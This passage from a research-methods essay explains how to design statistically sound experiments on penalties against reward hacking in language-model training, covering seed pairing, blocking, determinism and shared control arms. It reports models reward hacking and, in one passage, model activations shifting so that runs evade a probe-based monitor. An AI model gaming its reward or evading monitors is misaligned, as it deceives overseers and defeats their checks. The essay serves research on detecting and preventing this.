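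Sharing noise can also make one quantity more precise and another less so. Sakib built a small example where eight attempts at one task share the same grading error within a training step. This reduced the variance of the differences between their rewards by 9%, but made the variance of the resulting weight update 2.2 times as large. A lab should therefore judge pairing by the differences in its primary outcome, not by how similar the inputs or early training curves look. The example also shows a reason to avoid sharing draws among the responses within a run, which changes the training.

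### Setting up paired runs

The two runs in each pair share everything they can, and each new pair gets new random draws. The next table lists what the invented lab could share within each pair and what it should record.

| Source of randomness | Within a pair | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, including the adapter | Load the same file in both runs | A hash (a short fingerprint) of the file |
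| Order of the problems | Generate the whole order from the seed in advance | The order, or its hash |
| Sampling of responses | Compute a seed from the run's seed, step, problem and response number | The formula and the sampled responses |
| Random events in the environment | Label each event | The labels and their draws |
| Draws that only the intervention makes | Give them their own stream | The stream's seed |
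| A monitor run by an outside company | Use one fixed version; its internal randomness cannot be shared | The version and every request and reply |
| Rounding and timing | Use the same type of processor and software in both runs | Processor type and software versions |
| Final evaluation | Use the same prompts and response seeds | Prompts, seeds and responses |

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend seeding every source of randomness separately and reusing those seeds within each pair of runs. The version of PyTorch they used had only one global random number generator, so they seeded it before creating the weights and again before dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If the intervention adds a layer, the lab can still give both arms the same starting values for all the other layers.

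The data order should not depend on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model whose training others can audit, computes the order from only the seed and the text collection, so changing the number of processors affects only which processor loads each piece. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) explains that a program resuming from a checkpoint needs the generator's current state, because the original seed would restart the list of random numbers from the beginning. Labelled draws avoid this problem as long as the checkpoint stores the step number.

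Some randomness will remain outside the lab's control. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulation driven by language models, notes that its seed does not control an external model's version, sampling or retries. Environments that run at their own pace can also finish in a different order each time. *Jevolution* (2026), in which language models choose the actions of simulated animals, warns that runs with the same seed can have different random events once their choices and the order of completed requests diverge. It therefore saves each pair's starting state and its hash. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language-model agents, also does not claim that its distributed computations and asynchronous environments repeat exactly.

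Both runs in a pair should use the same type of machine. Sakib repeated one run on a different type of processor, and its average success during training was 0.902 instead of 0.852. The two methods differed by only 0.003 on average in that part of the study. One repetition cannot show that the processor caused the change, but the lab can easily rule out hardware differences within a pair by matching the machines. If all control runs used one type of machine and all intervention runs used another, the lab could not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the hardware.

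### Checking that the pairing works

A seed does not always control every source of randomness that researchers expect it to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the starting weights but was never passed to the generator that shuffled the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the data in the same order, and the spread between them reflected only differences in starting weights. Comparing the logged hashes would reveal this problem, because the data order should match within a pair and differ between pairs.

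The lab can test the whole pipeline with a placebo run, adapted from Buffalo and colleagues' ineffective vaccine. It runs the intervention code with the penalty set to zero and compares the responses with those from a control run on the same seed. If computation is deterministic, the responses should be identical. If they differ, some part of the intervention code is using up shared random draws. Twenty steps may be enough to find such a fault, using a twentieth of the compute of a full run. A match does not prove that the draws will stay aligned when the penalty is active, because the two runs' responses will then differ in length.

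If the computation is not deterministic, the lab can train a few control seeds twice to measure how much runs on the same seed differ. *The FID Lottery* (2026) did this for an image generator. When starting weights, data order and training noise all varied, a measure of image quality had a standard deviation of 0.438 between runs. With all three fixed, it was 0.047, so rounding differences accounted for about 1% of the variance. Rounding differences could account for far more in reinforcement learning, where they can change the training data. If two control runs on the same seed end as far apart as runs on different seeds, pairing control and intervention runs by seed is unlikely to help.

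If the lab uses one data order for all pairs, the result applies only to that order, so the order should differ from pair to pair. Bouthillier and colleagues measured how such shortcuts affect estimates of average performance on five tasks. On the task where varying only the starting weights worked best, even many runs gave an estimate about as precise as two runs in which every source of randomness varied, including the search for training settings.

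### Analysing differences within seeds

For each seed, the lab subtracts the control run's hacking rate from the intervention run's. It then applies a paired t-test, which treats the n differences as a single sample with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Patterson and colleagues also recommend plotting the differences over the course of training. In their example, the separate learning curves of two algorithms looked almost the same early on, but plotting the differences with a confidence interval made the comparison clearer.

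An ordinary two-sample test on paired runs gives the wrong error rates. With ten pairs and a ρ of 0.5, its false positive rate would be only about 1%, but its power would be about 32%, compared with 56% for the paired test, so the lab would lose all the power it had gained from pairing. With a ρ of −0.25, the false positive rate would rise to about 8%. The lab should therefore specify the paired test before training starts.

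If the differences are very irregular, the lab can check the result with a permutation test. For paired runs, the test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination, since either sign is equally likely if the penalty has no effect. Ten pairs give 1,024 combinations, but five give only 32, so with five pairs the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.06 even if every difference favours the penalty.

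A missing run also loses more data in a paired design, because the lab has to leave out the other run in the pair as well. If a machine fails, the lab should therefore repeat the run with the same seed. A run in which the model collapses still counts as hacking and should not be treated as missing.

Before relying on 16 pairs, the lab needs an estimate of σ_D. A pilot with only control runs cannot provide one, because it contains no differences between arms. Even ten pilot pairs would give only a rough estimate of the correlation ρ. If the estimate were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, so pairing could save most of the runs or require more than an unpaired design.

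## Whether paired runs stay correlated through training

Pairing helps only if the luck that two runs share at the start still affects their final results in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, it may not, because the penalty's first change to the weights also changes the responses that the model learns from. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, two paired runs might share only about the first thousand of their 100,000 responses.

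A simple model shows how much of the seed's influence has to survive. Suppose a run's final hacking rate differs from its arm's average by c + e. The first part, c, is the lasting effect of the shared draws, such as several hard problems early in training, and is the same in both arms. The second part, e, arises after the runs separate and is independent between them. The covariance between the arms is then the variance of c, and if both arms vary equally,

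ρ = σ_c²/(σ_c² + σ_e²).

In the invented example, runs have a standard deviation of 20 points. For ρ to be 0.5, c and e must each have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the lasting part has a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is only 0.25.

### A simulated economy in which seeds mattered to the end

Udit Sharma's *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that outcomes can stay correlated. In its simulated economy, a government learns to set taxes and spending while 100 households learn how much to work and save. In one arm, the government could also pay everyone a basic income, and it learned what amount to pay. Sharma trained both arms on the same 22 seeds and rewarded the government for raising GDP, reducing inequality, or both.

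The correlation between the arms was 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP. For wealth inequality it was 0.68 when the government pursued only GDP, and at least 0.91 otherwise. When the government pursued both goals, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. The coefficient is 0 under perfect equality and close to 1 when one household owns everything. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018. Matching the paired interval would have taken about twenty times as many independent runs. The interval for income inequality also excluded zero only when the runs were paired, and then only barely.

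Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income only adjusts policy within it. Runs with and without the basic income that shared a seed typically differed in GDP by less than 15% of the variation across seeds. This fits the explanation but adds little evidence beyond the correlations, because both compare the same outcomes. A shared seed also gave both governments the same starting conditions and random events, so some of the correlation may come from the economy rather than from what the governments learned.

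Runs in the coding environment often fall into two groups as well, one clean and one hacking. If the seed determined the group and the penalty only lowered the hacking rate within that group, ρ would be high. But a penalty is meant to move runs from the hacking group to the clean one. If it does so on some seeds and not others, for reasons unrelated to the control runs, much of the correlation disappears. A more effective penalty may therefore leave less correlation, just as synchronisation helped less when more women received the treatment in Klein and colleagues' childbirth simulation. Sharma tested one simulator and one kind of intervention, and notes that correlation can differ between outcomes and may be weaker where the seed controls less of the randomness.

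### How far a tiny change can spread

Experiments on supervised training show how quickly small differences can grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained an image classifier up to some step, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. They trained both to the end on the same images in the same order, with all other randomness removed. To compare the finished networks, they blended the two sets of weights in various proportions and measured how much worse the blends performed than the originals. A large drop in performance, called a barrier, means the networks have reached separate solutions.

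Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. Changes made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, which is one argument for starting both arms from a shared mid-training checkpoint. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a tiny early change also made two copies of a network disagree on a large share of test images, while a late change of the same size made little difference.

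These networks started from random weights, whereas a language-model experiment usually starts from a pretrained model. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable, but more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT on five language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of them. OLMo, a larger model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases. In their image classifiers, larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate increased stability, while the Adam optimizer reduced it.

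Two models can have very different weights and still have similar hacking rates. In Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned language models, the distance between two sets of weights had little or no relation to the barrier between them, and the hacking rate is a much coarser measure than either distance or barrier. If a seed puts many hard problems early in training, both runs may learn to hack by different routes and end with similarly high rates. A small difference between runs could also lead to very different hacking rates if it determines whether a run discovers the hack before it learns to solve the problems honestly.

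The supervised evidence also doesn't show whether paired runs stay correlated in reinforcement learning. Kwok and colleagues' copies kept training on the same correctly labelled images, which could have limited how far their behaviour drifted apart. Paired reinforcement-learning runs receive the same problems, but each learns from its own responses, so once the runs behave differently, they also train on different data.

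Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested part of this question on five simulated control tasks. For each task, they made ten combinations of starting weights and initial experience, and trained two runs from each. The paired runs shared no later random draws. Their scores had a correlation near zero, so a bad start probably doesn't explain why some runs failed early and never recovered. Ten pairs give a noisy estimate for any one task, but the result was similar on all five. Fully synchronised pairs would also share the later random draws, so their correlation could be higher. For a lab that trains an adapter, the result suggests that loading the same starting file in both arms is worthwhile but may not achieve much alone.

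### Correlations in language-model training

No study of reinforcement learning on language models appears to have reported a seed correlation, for a safety intervention or any other. A few studies include enough detail to calculate one.

The largest set of results is in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which rewards responses at random to find out what training can bring out of a model without telling it which answers are correct. One experiment trained the same checkpoint of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion parameters, on different kinds of prompts and tested every run on the same 200 arithmetic problems. Across 32 shared seeds, the correlation between runs trained on arithmetic questions and runs trained on random tokens with the same instructions was −0.10. On 16 of those seeds, the experiment also included runs trained on arithmetic questions with their words shuffled and runs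 trained on questions about unrelated subjects. Runs trained on the original arithmetic questions had a correlation of 0.01 with the shuffled-question runs and 0.64 with the unrelated-question runs, though the latter falls to 0.31 when one seed is removed.

Another experiment in the study trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from before and one from after the start of a later phase of pretraining. Both were trained on the same saved responses, so their data could not diverge, and with the same random rewards and starting adapter. Although the paired runs shared nearly all their randomness, their final scores were barely correlated. Over 16 sets of runs, the correlation was 0.13 with one source of responses and 0.02 with the other.

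Paired runs may stay more correlated in an experiment that tests a penalty on reward hacking, because its two arms share a starting model and a set of prompts, while the arms in these experiments differed in one or the other. Random rewards also give training no consistent direction, so chance may affect the result more than it would under a real reward.

Experiments with three shared seeds seem to show much stronger correlations. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared the standard algorithm GRPO with a new method on mathematics problems. Its standard deviations and within-seed differences imply a correlation of 0.98 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.81 for one with seven billion. But three pairs are too few to establish such figures. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which also compared GRPO with a new method on three seeds, the correlation was 0.97 for the share of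 problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts, but −1.00 for single attempts by the same six models.

*LocusRL* (2026) trained language models to play Connect Four. Across seven seeds, the within-seed effect of one intervention ranged from −17 to +17 percentage points and averaged close to zero. The correlation between paired runs cannot be calculated from these differences without knowing the spread of results in each arm, but sharing a seed evidently did not keep the paired runs close.

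Supervised training gives mixed results too. In *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), a study of pretraining for robot-control models, the differences between arms on three shared seeds varied much less than either arm's scores. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts, either by changing all their weights or by training an adapter. Both arms used the same initialization and batch order, but the correlation between them over 15 seeds was −0.36. Pairing widened the confidence interval, though the negative correlation raised the variance of the difference by only about 14% because one arm's standard deviation was five times the other's.

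The next table gives the correlations based on at least 15 seeds. The intervals are approximate, especially where a few extreme runs dominate.

| Study and arms compared | Shared seeds | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probe with Participation Trophies*: arithmetic questions and random tokens | 32 | −0.10 | −0.44 to 0.25 |
| The same: original and shuffled questions | 16 | 0.01 | −0.49 to 0.50 |
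| The same: arithmetic and unrelated questions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.22 to 0.86 |
| The same: two checkpoints, responses from the earlier one | 16 | 0.13 | −0.39 to 0.59 |
| The same: two checkpoints, responses from the later one | 16 | 0.02 | −0.48 to 0.51 |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*: all weights and adapter | 15 | −0.36 | −0.74 to 0.19 |

Four of the six correlations are close to zero, and five of the six intervals include zero. None of these experiments tested a safety penalty, so the invented lab cannot infer its own ρ from them. But the results make it risky to assume a ρ of 0.5, the value at which 16 pairs would be enough.

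### Randomness that a shared seed does not remove

Paired runs can diverge before the intervention has any effect if the computation is not deterministic. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone tested this in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games. They seeded every source of randomness and turned on deterministic routines for the graphics processor, and five runs on Breakout then gave identical results. Next, they let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. Differences in the processor's arithmetic alone made the scores diverge, increasingly so as training went on. The deterministic program still gave different results on different machines. They suggested combining determinism with paired tests as future work.

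Language-model training runs can diverge just as early. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated post-training, the phase that follows general training on text, with the same base model, seed and division of work among processors. In short test runs, the losses of two such runs matched for two steps and differed from the third step onward. Changing the type of processor can have a similar effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares models that always choose the most probable token, and notes that once one token differs, the two texts never converge again.

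Thinking Machines Lab's routines add numbers in the same order regardless of load, but other sources of variation remain. Large models run on several processors at once, and changing the number of processors can change the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents routines that avoid this.

The software that generates responses also differs from the software that updates the weights. The two usually add numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same response (vLLM, 2025). The update then treats the response as if a slightly different model had written it. This error disappears if the two calculations match exactly.

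Determinism used to slow generation considerably, but it now slows it much less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that many fast routines already give the same result for every batch size, and that results vary when the software switches between routines or their settings. Fixing the few values that control this choice made generation deterministic and added 4 to 17% to the time per token. The deterministic modes built into existing software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal generation. With the new method, seeded responses for reinforcement learning repeated exactly on models with up to 70 billion weights, even when the software grouped the requests differently.

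If determinism adds little overhead, it is a practical way to check that two arms are synchronised before the penalty takes effect. It may do little to keep the runs correlated until the end of training, because the penalty is itself a disturbance. If training amplifies tiny differences, the runs will separate soon after the first flagged response, even if their arithmetic is identical. If training dampens them, rounding errors would probably not have mattered much anyway. The invented lab should therefore use determinism if the overhead is no more than a few percent, but should not plan for fewer runs because of it.

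### When every control run hacks

If every control run has the same outcome, pairing cannot reduce the variance of the difference between arms, even if the paired runs are perfectly synchronised. The covariance between the arms is then zero, so all of that variance comes from the intervention arm.

Outcomes judged only at the end of training are prone to this problem. Wong and colleagues train long enough for hacking to develop fully wherever it occurs, then count the share of runs that hacked. This suits their question of whether an intervention prevents hacking, but it discards most of the information about how the seed affects when hacking develops.

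Suppose their ten unmonitored runs on hard problems, all of which hacked, had shared seeds with the ten on easy problems, six of which hacked. The standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, the exact McNemar test, uses only the pairs in which the two runs differ. Four pairs would differ, each with hacking only on the hard problems. If neither condition encouraged hacking more than the other, the hacking run in each of these pairs would be equally likely to come from either condition, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, compared with 0.087 from the unpaired test. The McNemar test can give a significant result at the 0.05 level only if at least six pairs differ, and if exactly six do, all must differ in the same direction.

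Adding pairs whose two runs have the same outcome does not lower the p-value. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, four of 32 runs on random tokens with the arithmetic instructions improved by more than ten points, compared with none of the 32 without them, and the p-value was again 0.125. A graded outcome from the same runs provided much stronger evidence of an effect. On all 32 seeds, the run with the instructions changed more, for better or worse (p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰).

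An arm doesn't have to be completely uniform for the correlation to suffer. Suppose control runs hack with probability p₀ and intervention runs with a lower probability p₁. The correlation is highest when the control run hacks on every seed on which the intervention run hacks, which gives

maximum ρ = √(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))).

If 90% of control runs and 50% of intervention runs hack, ρ cannot exceed 0.33, however well the lab aligns the random draws.

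A paired comparison can use the onset step instead. For each seed, the lab can record which run began hacking first, counting a run that never hacked as later than one that did. If the control run came first on all ten seeds, the two-sided p-value would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. That result would show that the penalty delays or prevents hacking but not by how much, so the comparison is better as a secondary result. The invented lab's primary outcome does not have the problem, because its control models' hacking rates vary widely around 40%.

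### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

To estimate ρ, a lab trains several pairs and compares their final hacking rates. If xᵢ is the control rate and yᵢ the intervention rate on seed i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two arms, the estimate is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The sampling distribution of r is lopsided, so statisticians usually calculate its interval on another scale, with Fisher's transformation:

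z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3).

For an r of 0.5 from ten pairs, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.19 to 1.29, or from −0.19 to 0.86 for ρ. With three pairs, the standard error formula divides by zero, so the method gives no interval.

The following table shows the interval around an estimated ρ of 0.5 for larger pilots. The last column gives the number of pairs the invented lab would need for 80% power if ρ were at either end of the interval and each arm's standard deviation were known to be 20 points.

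| Pairs in the pilot | 95% interval for ρ | Pairs needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 36 to 7 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 28 to 9 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 23 to 11 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 21 to 13 |

A pilot large enough to estimate ρ well would need more runs than the experiment it was meant to shorten. Combining pairs from earlier experiments on the same task makes more sense, if the interventions were similar. Other groups could contribute if they published every run's outcome next to its seed.

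The lab should also plot the pairs before trusting r. The interval assumes outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, and a single extreme seed can double the estimate, as it did in the comparison of arithmetic with unrelated questions. Evaluation noise tends to lower the estimate, because independent errors in measuring the two models weaken the correlation between their scores. In the invented example, a true ρ of 0.5 would appear as about 0.33 if the lab tested each model on only ten responses. With 700 responses, the reduction is negligible.

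Until it has better evidence, the lab can plan as if ρ were zero and pair its runs anyway. This takes 30 pairs, which is two more runs in total than the unpaired design. The experiment will then have 80% power to detect the 15-point drop if ρ is zero, about 98% if ρ is 0.5, and about 71% if ρ is −0.25.

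## Blocking: grouping runs by known sources of variation

Pairing runs by seed helps only if both runs still respond similarly to the same random draws at the end of training, and there is little evidence that they do. Blocking relies on a weaker assumption. A block is a group of runs that share a known source of variation, such as a base model, a starting checkpoint, a data order, a type of processor or a software version. In a randomised block design, every block has the same number of runs in each arm. The lab assigns runs to arms at random within each block, then compares arms within blocks.

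The online handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rule "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." The handbook's *Randomized block designs* gives an example from a chip factory. Engineers want to compare four dosages of an implanted material, with three wafers (discs of silicon) at each dosage. Furnace firings vary slightly, and the twelve test wafers can't all go in together because production wafers have priority. The engineers therefore put one wafer of each dosage into each of three firings. A lab that gets only a few processors at a time is in much the same position.

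### How block differences leave the error term

The model behind the design has one term for each influence:

outcome = overall mean + arm effect + block effect + error.

Suppose the invented lab compares its penalty with screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. The lab trains one run per arm from each of four starting checkpoints. The table shows the final hacking rates in percent.

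| Starting checkpoint | Control | Penalty | Screening | Block mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| B | 28 | 21 | 29 | 26 |
| C | 48 | 33 | 27 | 36 |
| D | 58 | 41 | 57 | 52 |
| Arm mean | 40 | 25 | 31 | 32 |

The control runs range from 26% to 58%, mostly because the checkpoints differ. But a block effect raises or lowers every arm in its row equally, so it cancels when the lab subtracts one arm from another. The penalty's reductions within the four rows are 21, 7, 15 and 17 points, which vary much less than the control runs do.

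The squared distances of the twelve results from their arm means add up to 2,560. If the lab ignored the blocks, all of this would count as error. Differences between blocks account for 2,328 of it, so including them in the analysis leaves 232 as error. This lowers the standard error of the difference between two arms from 11.9 points to 4.4. The 95% interval for the reduction due to the penalty is then 4 to 26 points, instead of −12 to 42.

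Gains of this size occur in practice. *Randomized Complete Block Designs (RCBD's)*, a set of course notes, analyses a trial of estrogen and weight gain in sixteen sheep from four ranches. Without blocking by ranch, the trial would have needed about 5.5 times as many sheep to be equally precise. The same formula gives a figure of about 5.8 for the runs in the invented table.

Blocking can only remove variation that the experiment would otherwise contain. If the lab planned to start every run from checkpoint C, differences between checkpoints would add no noise, so blocking on them would not help.

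### How blocks differ from common random numbers

According to *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency* (Barton, Nakayama and Schruben, 2017), the simulation researchers Conway, Johnson and Maxwell suggested in 1959 that comparing alternatives on identical random numbers could be considered the limiting case of blocking. Experimenters make blocks as uniform as they can, and a block is most uniform when its runs share every random draw.

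An ordinary block needs only a shared condition, so it can work where synchronisation fails. Two runs can share a data order even after their sampled responses have diverged. A lab can't control the randomness inside an outside company's monitor, but it can train both arms in the same week, against the same version of the monitor.

If blocks explain a share R of the between-run variance, R replaces the seed correlation ρ in the formula for paired runs. Suppose data order accounted for half the variance in the invented example. The lab could draw eight orders and train two control runs and two penalty runs on each. These 32 runs would have slightly more than 80% power to detect the 15-point drop. Without blocks, the lab would need 58 runs for about the same power.

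Half is probably too optimistic for data order, because paired runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* were only weakly correlated even when they shared much more than data order. Base models, checkpoints and environments differ more from one another than two shuffles of the same problems do, so blocking on them is more likely to help if the experiment includes several.

### When blocks explain nothing

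If an experiment runs each of a arms once in each of b blocks, an unblocked analysis has a(b − 1) degrees of freedom for error and a blocked one has (a − 1)(b − 1). Estimating the block effects uses the other b − 1. In the table above, the degrees of freedom fall from nine to six, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.26 to 2.45. If the checkpoints had all been equivalent, blocking would have made the interval about 8% wider.

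Blocking does not increase the expected error variance in this case, because it reduces the error sum of squares, on average, in the same proportion as the degrees of freedom. The course notes mistakenly say that the variance would be larger, because they divide the same sum of squares by nine degrees of freedom without blocking and by six with it.

Larger blocks use up fewer degrees of freedom. If the lab divides its original 20 runs into five blocks of four, with two runs per arm in each, it keeps 14 of 18 degrees of freedom. The multiplier rises only from 2.10 to 2.14, so blocking improves precision if the blocks explain more than about 4% of the variance, compared with 14% for ten pairs.

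*Chapter 4 Supplemental Text Material*, a companion to a textbook on experimental design, advises experimenters to block when in doubt, as long as a moderate number of degrees of freedom remain. In one example, an engineer tests how five levels of lighting affect defects on an assembly line, blocking on both day and work station. Each level appears once at every station and on four of the five days. Defects vary between days and between stations no more than random error would explain, but the effect of lighting is still clear.

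### Branching from a checkpoint

A lab can create its own blocks by training one model to a chosen step, saving it, and then continuing to train a copy under each arm. The copies share everything that happened before that step. Simulation researchers have long used a similar method, comparing systems from common initial conditions, which Barton and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by Conway.

If k runs share their first s steps, the lab trains those steps once instead of k times, which saves (k − 1)s steps. Suppose the invented lab trains ten models for 100 steps and continues each to step 400 twice, once with the penalty and once without. It trains 7,000 steps instead of 8,000, saving one eighth. Branching at step 300 would save three eighths. Runs that branch later may also stay more alike, since in supervised training, small changes make runs diverge less when they come later.

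But branching later narrows the question that the experiment can answer. It measures the effect of adding the penalty at that checkpoint, to a model that has trained without it until then. The lab wants to know whether a penalty present from the start prevents hacking. By step 100, unprotected models in *Steering RL Training* had typically begun to hack, so a penalty added then would have to reverse the hacking. Branching at step 20 stays close to the lab's question but saves only 2.5% of the training.

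Twenty runs branched from one checkpoint are not independent replications of the whole training. Suppose random events after the branch give each run a standard deviation of 14 points, and the penalty's true effect varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten branches per arm, the standard error is 6.3 points for the effect from that checkpoint, but 11.8 points for the average effect over new training runs. Adding more branches from the same checkpoint cannot reduce the second standard error below 10 points.

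If each of ten checkpoints supplies one branch per arm, the standard error for the average effect is 7.0 points. If the branches start at step 100, this design takes only 15% more training steps than branching every run from one checkpoint. The lab should analyse the results as ten differences between arms, one per checkpoint.

### Blocks for finding out where a result holds

So far, we have treated differences between blocks as unwanted variation to remove. A lab may also include several base models or environments to learn whether an intervention works on all of them. The calculation starts the same way, but the findings now include any difference in the intervention's effect between blocks, which is called an arm-by-block interaction.

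With one run per arm in each block, the lab can't tell an interaction from error. In the invented table, the penalty lowered hacking by 21 points from checkpoint A and by 7 from checkpoint B. The difference could mean that the penalty works better on A, or that one of the four runs was unusual. A second run in every cell would let the lab estimate the error separately from any interaction.

Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. For example, a penalty that halves the rate of hacking might lower it from 60% to 30% in one model and from 20% to 10% in another. The effect is then 30 percentage points in the first model and 10 in the second, although the ratio is the same in both.

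In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an interaction that averaging over models would hide. They trained three base models on survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree most often. The share of training answers from one group ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then measured amplification, or how much more one-sided the model's answers were than its training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the trained model gave the Democratic answer 80% of the time, amplification was 10 points.

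Each model went through five training paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. One path ended there, and the others added GRPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), or both in either order. DPO trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. On average, the path with DPO followed by GRPO amplified least. The next table shows how many percentage points amplification changed when DPO was added between fine-tuning and GRPO. The groups differed by party, education or religion.

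| Base model | Party | Education | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.2 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −9.1 | −9.5 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +4.2 | +1.1 | +5.0 |

Adding DPO reduced amplification in two models and seems to have increased it in the third. Whether chance could explain this depends on how much results vary between seeds. For the party questions, Liu and colleagues repeated every path with two more seeds and retrained every stage for each seed, so the variation they measured includes chance differences from the early stages. For Qwen, amplification at a single mix of opinions typically varied between seeds by about 7 points without DPO and 3 points with it.

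The figures in the table average over eight mixes. This reduces the noise by an unknown amount, because the final runs of each path branch from one checkpoint and share its random variation. Qwen's rise of 4.2 points could have a standard deviation of anywhere from about 3 to 8 points, so it may be chance. Llama's fall of 11.2 points is about three standard deviations even in the worst case. The stronger evidence for an interaction is that each model's changes have the same sign for all three attributes, which used separate training data.

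How far such a result generalises depends on the number of blocks. If we average each row and treat the three models as a sample of base models, the mean change is −4.5 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 13. More seeds would make the estimate for these three models more precise, but narrowing that interval much would require more models.

Even the choice of data orders can limit a conclusion. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on responses from three of their unmonitored runs. They then used it as the monitor in new runs on those three seeds and on seven others. The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, but on the seven new seeds the activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations did not shift on the three old seeds, so the researchers would have missed this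 evasion if they had tested only those.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting an average effect of the same size. Suppose the invented lab uses two base models and wants to know whether the penalty's effect differs between them by 15 points. It would be comparing two differences, each based on half the runs, so the standard error is twice that of the average effect. For 80% power the lab would need nearly 230 runs, four times as many as for an average effect of 15 points. Most labs can therefore expect to detect only large interactions.

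### Doing the control runs first

Labs often train their control arm first and add interventions later. Suppose a software update in between raises hacking by 10 points in every new run. A penalty that lowers hacking by 15 points would then appear to lower it by only 5. Adding more runs wouldn't correct this error, because time and treatment are confounded: they change together, so the data can't separate their effects. The same problem arises if each arm runs on its own cluster of processors.

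The coding environment shows how much can change between versions of an experiment. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), the model did not hack in any of the three runs with a probe-based penalty. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the model hacked in most runs with such a penalty. The 2025 probe was trained on held-out problems from the same dataset, while the 2026 probe was trained on other kinds of data, and the 2026 runs were twice as long. Comparing an intervention from one study with controls from the other would confound the intervention's effect with these differences.

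Researchers can fix this by treating each period on each cluster as a block. The hypothetical lab could do its 20 runs in five batches, each with two control runs and two penalty runs in random order. An update between batches would then affect both arms equally.

A lab that adds an intervention halfway through an experiment also needs new control runs. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* (Bennett and Mander, 2020) reports that the current practice in medicine is to compare an added treatment only with control patients who joined the trial during the same period.

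### Several interventions with one control arm

Law (2022), in *Optimal Patient Allocation in Multi-Arm Clinical Trials*, gives a short derivation of the rule that a control arm shared by k interventions should have √k times as many runs as each of them. Let each intervention have n runs and the control arm Rn, for a total of N = (R + k)n. The variance of each comparison is

σ²(1/n + 1/(Rn)) = (σ²/N) × (R + k + 1 + k/R).

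Only R and k/R depend on the allocation, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at R = √k.

For the three penalties in the earlier power calculation, equal arms needed 39 runs each, or 156 in all. With the square-root rule, 53 control runs and 31 runs per penalty give the same precision with 146. The gains are modest when there are few interventions, although Neuhäuser, Mackowiak and Ruxton (2021), in *Unequal sample sizes according to the square-root allocation rule*, call the gains in power substantial. Law calculated savings of 1% for two treatments and 8% for five, at a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power. The rule matters more in large benchmarks. Wong and colleagues give their baselines the same ten seeds as each intervention, although many interventions share those baselines. With twelve interventions of ten runs each, raising the control arm from 10 runs to 35 would cut the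 variance of every comparison by 36% and increase the total number of runs by only 19%.

Sharing controls also makes the comparisons depend on one another. If the control runs happen to hack unusually often, every intervention looks more effective than it is. The correlation between two comparisons is 1/(R + 1), which is 0.5 with equal arms and 0.37 with the square-root rule for three interventions. If two interventions do nothing, both will appear to reduce hacking significantly about 0.06% of the time with separate control arms, and about 0.5% of the time with one shared control arm of equal size. Several successes against the same controls are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of successes in separate experiments.

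### Testing combined interventions
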